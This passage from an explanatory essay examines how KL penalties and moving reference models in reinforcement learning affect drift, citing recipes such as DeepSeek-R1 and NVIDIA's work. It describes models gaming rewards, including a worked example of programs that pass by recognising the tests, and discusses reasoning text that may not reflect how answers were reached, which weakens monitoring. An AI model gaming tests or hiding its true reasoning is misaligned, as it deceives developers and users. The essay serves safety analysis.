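| 3 | 8.2% | 0.17 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 18.7% | 0.11 | 2.36 |
| 5 | 35.0% | 0.09 | 3.17 |

An engineer who monitored only the divergence from the previous stage would see it shrink after the second stage, while the probability of forgery rose to 35%. Measuring the divergence from the original model would reveal the drift, but this requires a frozen copy of that model.

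Moving the reference can improve average quality. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares resetting the reference with keeping it fixed and lowering the penalty to β/i in stage i. The two methods have the same optimum if every stage converges. Lowering the penalty did better than keeping it constant, but resetting did better still. According to the paper, this is because a reset keeps the model near outputs already found to be good in the previous stage. It lets the model move gradually, which helps while the reward model is accurate nearby.

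Resets also make accidental changes permanent. At the exact optimum, outputs with the same reward keep their original proportions through any number of stages. Real training disturbs these proportions, and the penalty with a fixed reference pulls them back toward their original values. After a reset, the penalty pulls toward the disturbed proportions instead.

Developers can also tie a model directly to human text. Lambert describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT training added a reward for giving high probability to pretraining documents. This reward ties the model to human text even if the reference moves. Like a forward KL penalty, however, it mainly discourages the model from forgetting how people write and does little to prevent rare new behaviour.

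### What reasoning recipes do with the KL term

Reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Most published recipes use versions of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which draws several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common KL coefficient for such training, but many recipes now use less or none:

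| Treatment of the KL term | Recipes |
|---|---|
| Omitted | Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo, Skywork-OR1, Magistral, RAGEN |
| Kept | Light-R1, Logic-RL |
| Kept small, with a reference that moves | DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B |

The list draws on Lambert's overview, the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and two developers' own reports. According to the survey, the Open-Reasoner-Zero team found that the penalty could stop answers from growing longer. The Skywork-OR1 team found that it held the model so close to the reference that scores on a mathematics competition stopped improving. But substantial gains were also reported for the two recipes in the table that kept the penalty, so it doesn't always prevent progress.

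Lambert adds that reasoning runs have grown longer and that their rewards are harder to over-optimize than a learned reward model. Both points weaken the engineering reason for a penalty but not the safety reason.

In one experiment described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports a coefficient of 0.0001 and at least three resets of the reference. The penalty helped keep the model's answers varied and its training stable, but it gradually dominated the objective and slowed learning. NVIDIA's team reset the reference when progress stalled or test results fell.

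The same report argues that other researchers' reasons for dropping the penalty apply mostly to runs that begin from a base model. NVIDIA began from a model that already wrote coherent reasoning and was worth staying near. But that model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so even a fixed reference would have been some distance from the imitation prior.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also penalizes divergence from a periodically refreshed reference while training a model to give shorter answers. Without the penalty, the model could change too fast and learn to stop early instead of reasoning. The moving reference slows such changes without limiting how far the model can eventually move from its starting point.

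Recipes without a KL term usually still limit each update by clipping. In NVIDIA's version, the training objective gives no benefit for raising a probability more than 40% above its value under the model that generated the samples. But updated versions of the model generate later samples, so ten 40% increases in a row would make an output about 29 times as likely.

These recipes are weak evidence about the leading closed models, whose developers publish far less about training. Lambert also warns that a report may leave out a technique its developers used. Published formulas can also mislead. *DeepTool* (2026), a method for training models to reason with software tools, includes a KL term in its objective but lists the term's coefficient as 0.0, which cancels it.

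### What a tiny penalty can still do

At the coefficients in these recipes, the general limit of exp(R/β) is useless. For rewards of 0 and 1, it is about 7 × 10¹⁰ at β = 0.04 and far larger at 0.001. A pass-or-fail reward provides a better limit, though. Suppose the reference passes the check with probability p. Under the tilted distribution, the density ratio of every passing output is

exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(1/β)) < 1/p

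If the reference passes 20% of the time, no output can become more than five times as likely, however small β is. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference conditional on passing, which is a quantilizer with q equal to the pass rate p. Moving the reference any number of times can't take the optimum beyond this distribution.

At β = 0 the limit disappears. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then does not refer to the base model. Any distribution over passing outputs earns the full reward, including one that always returns the same output.

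Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's attempts is an honest program that passes the tests, and one in 10,000 is a program that cheats by recognizing the tests. If the penalty coefficient β is tiny but positive, about 9% of the optimal model's passing programs cheat. With no penalty, a model that always cheats is also optimal, and the details of training determine the outcome. A coefficient of 0.0001 may be too weak to bring a finite run near the exact optimum, so it could have little practical advantage over zero. A program can also pass a set of tests without doing what its users need, although *Scaling Up RL* says that verifiable rewards avoid the vulnerabilities of learned reward models.

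### How far reasoning training moves a model

One way to compare a trained model with its base is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) summarizes work by Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that base models catch up with their trained versions when k is large. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model produce solutions it could already find. The 2026 paper also cites other work in which answers became less varied.

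Simple reweighting would have this effect. If a base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 500 attempts include at least one success 99.3% of the time. Training that raised its success rate to 90% would greatly improve pass@1 but could hardly improve pass@500. When k is large, the model can also hit on a short numerical answer by luck, so a high pass@k doesn't always mean the base model could reason its way to a solution.

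The question remains open, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Its subtitle describes reinforcement learning's contribution as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". If this is right, much of the change lies in short decisions, which a KL penalty summed over tokens hardly discourages. NVIDIA reports that prolonged training improved pass@1 on logic puzzles by an average of 54.8%, but a gain in pass@1 could come from making rare solutions common.

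*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* supports the narrower view with 910 training runs on small models in thirteen settings, two of which had a KL coefficient of 1. In every setting, the number of groups of attempts that contained a success explained the results better than the number of problems or attempts did. But the fitted curve failed to predict results for new model sizes, so it is weak evidence about large models.

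Staying within the base model's range would in any case be only a modest safeguard, because that range includes things the model does only once in 1,000 attempts. Training that turns such a rare proof into a routine output could do the same for an equally rare way of cheating, if the reward favours it.

Lambert describes a more encouraging result from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who compared how much models forget when they learn new tasks through reinforcement learning and through supervised fine-tuning. Among the many policies that solve a task, reinforcement learning tended to find one with a small KL divergence from the original model. This divergence, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the models forgot about old tasks. The advantage of reinforcement learning came from training on the model's own outputs, since each update starts from things the model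 already does.

Lambert also reports a navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues in which the difference was large. When the researchers tested the models with directions given in a different way, they found that reinforcement learning had raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning had lowered it to 1.3%.

These findings show that reinforcement learning can preserve a model's abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does, but not that it keeps rare harmful behaviour rare. Forward KL, the divergence that predicts forgetting, is hardly affected by new behaviour. Long runs also sample many answers. DeepSeek's experiment generated 512 per step, or 204,800 between changes of the reference model. A trick with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear about twice in that many answers, and training would reinforce it if it received a high reward.

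Readers can notice some of the drift. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Lambert lists R1 among several models whose developers also rewarded reasoning in one language.

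Readable reasoning can be a poor guide to how a model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) separates two properties that a person monitoring the text needs. The reasoning has to influence the answer, and it has to be explicit enough to lead someone else to the same answer. The researchers test the second property by giving another model only the reasoning and asking it to predict the answer. As the title states, rewarding correct answers guarantees neither property. A reward for using one language makes the text easier to read, but it doesn't reward the model for relying on what it writes.
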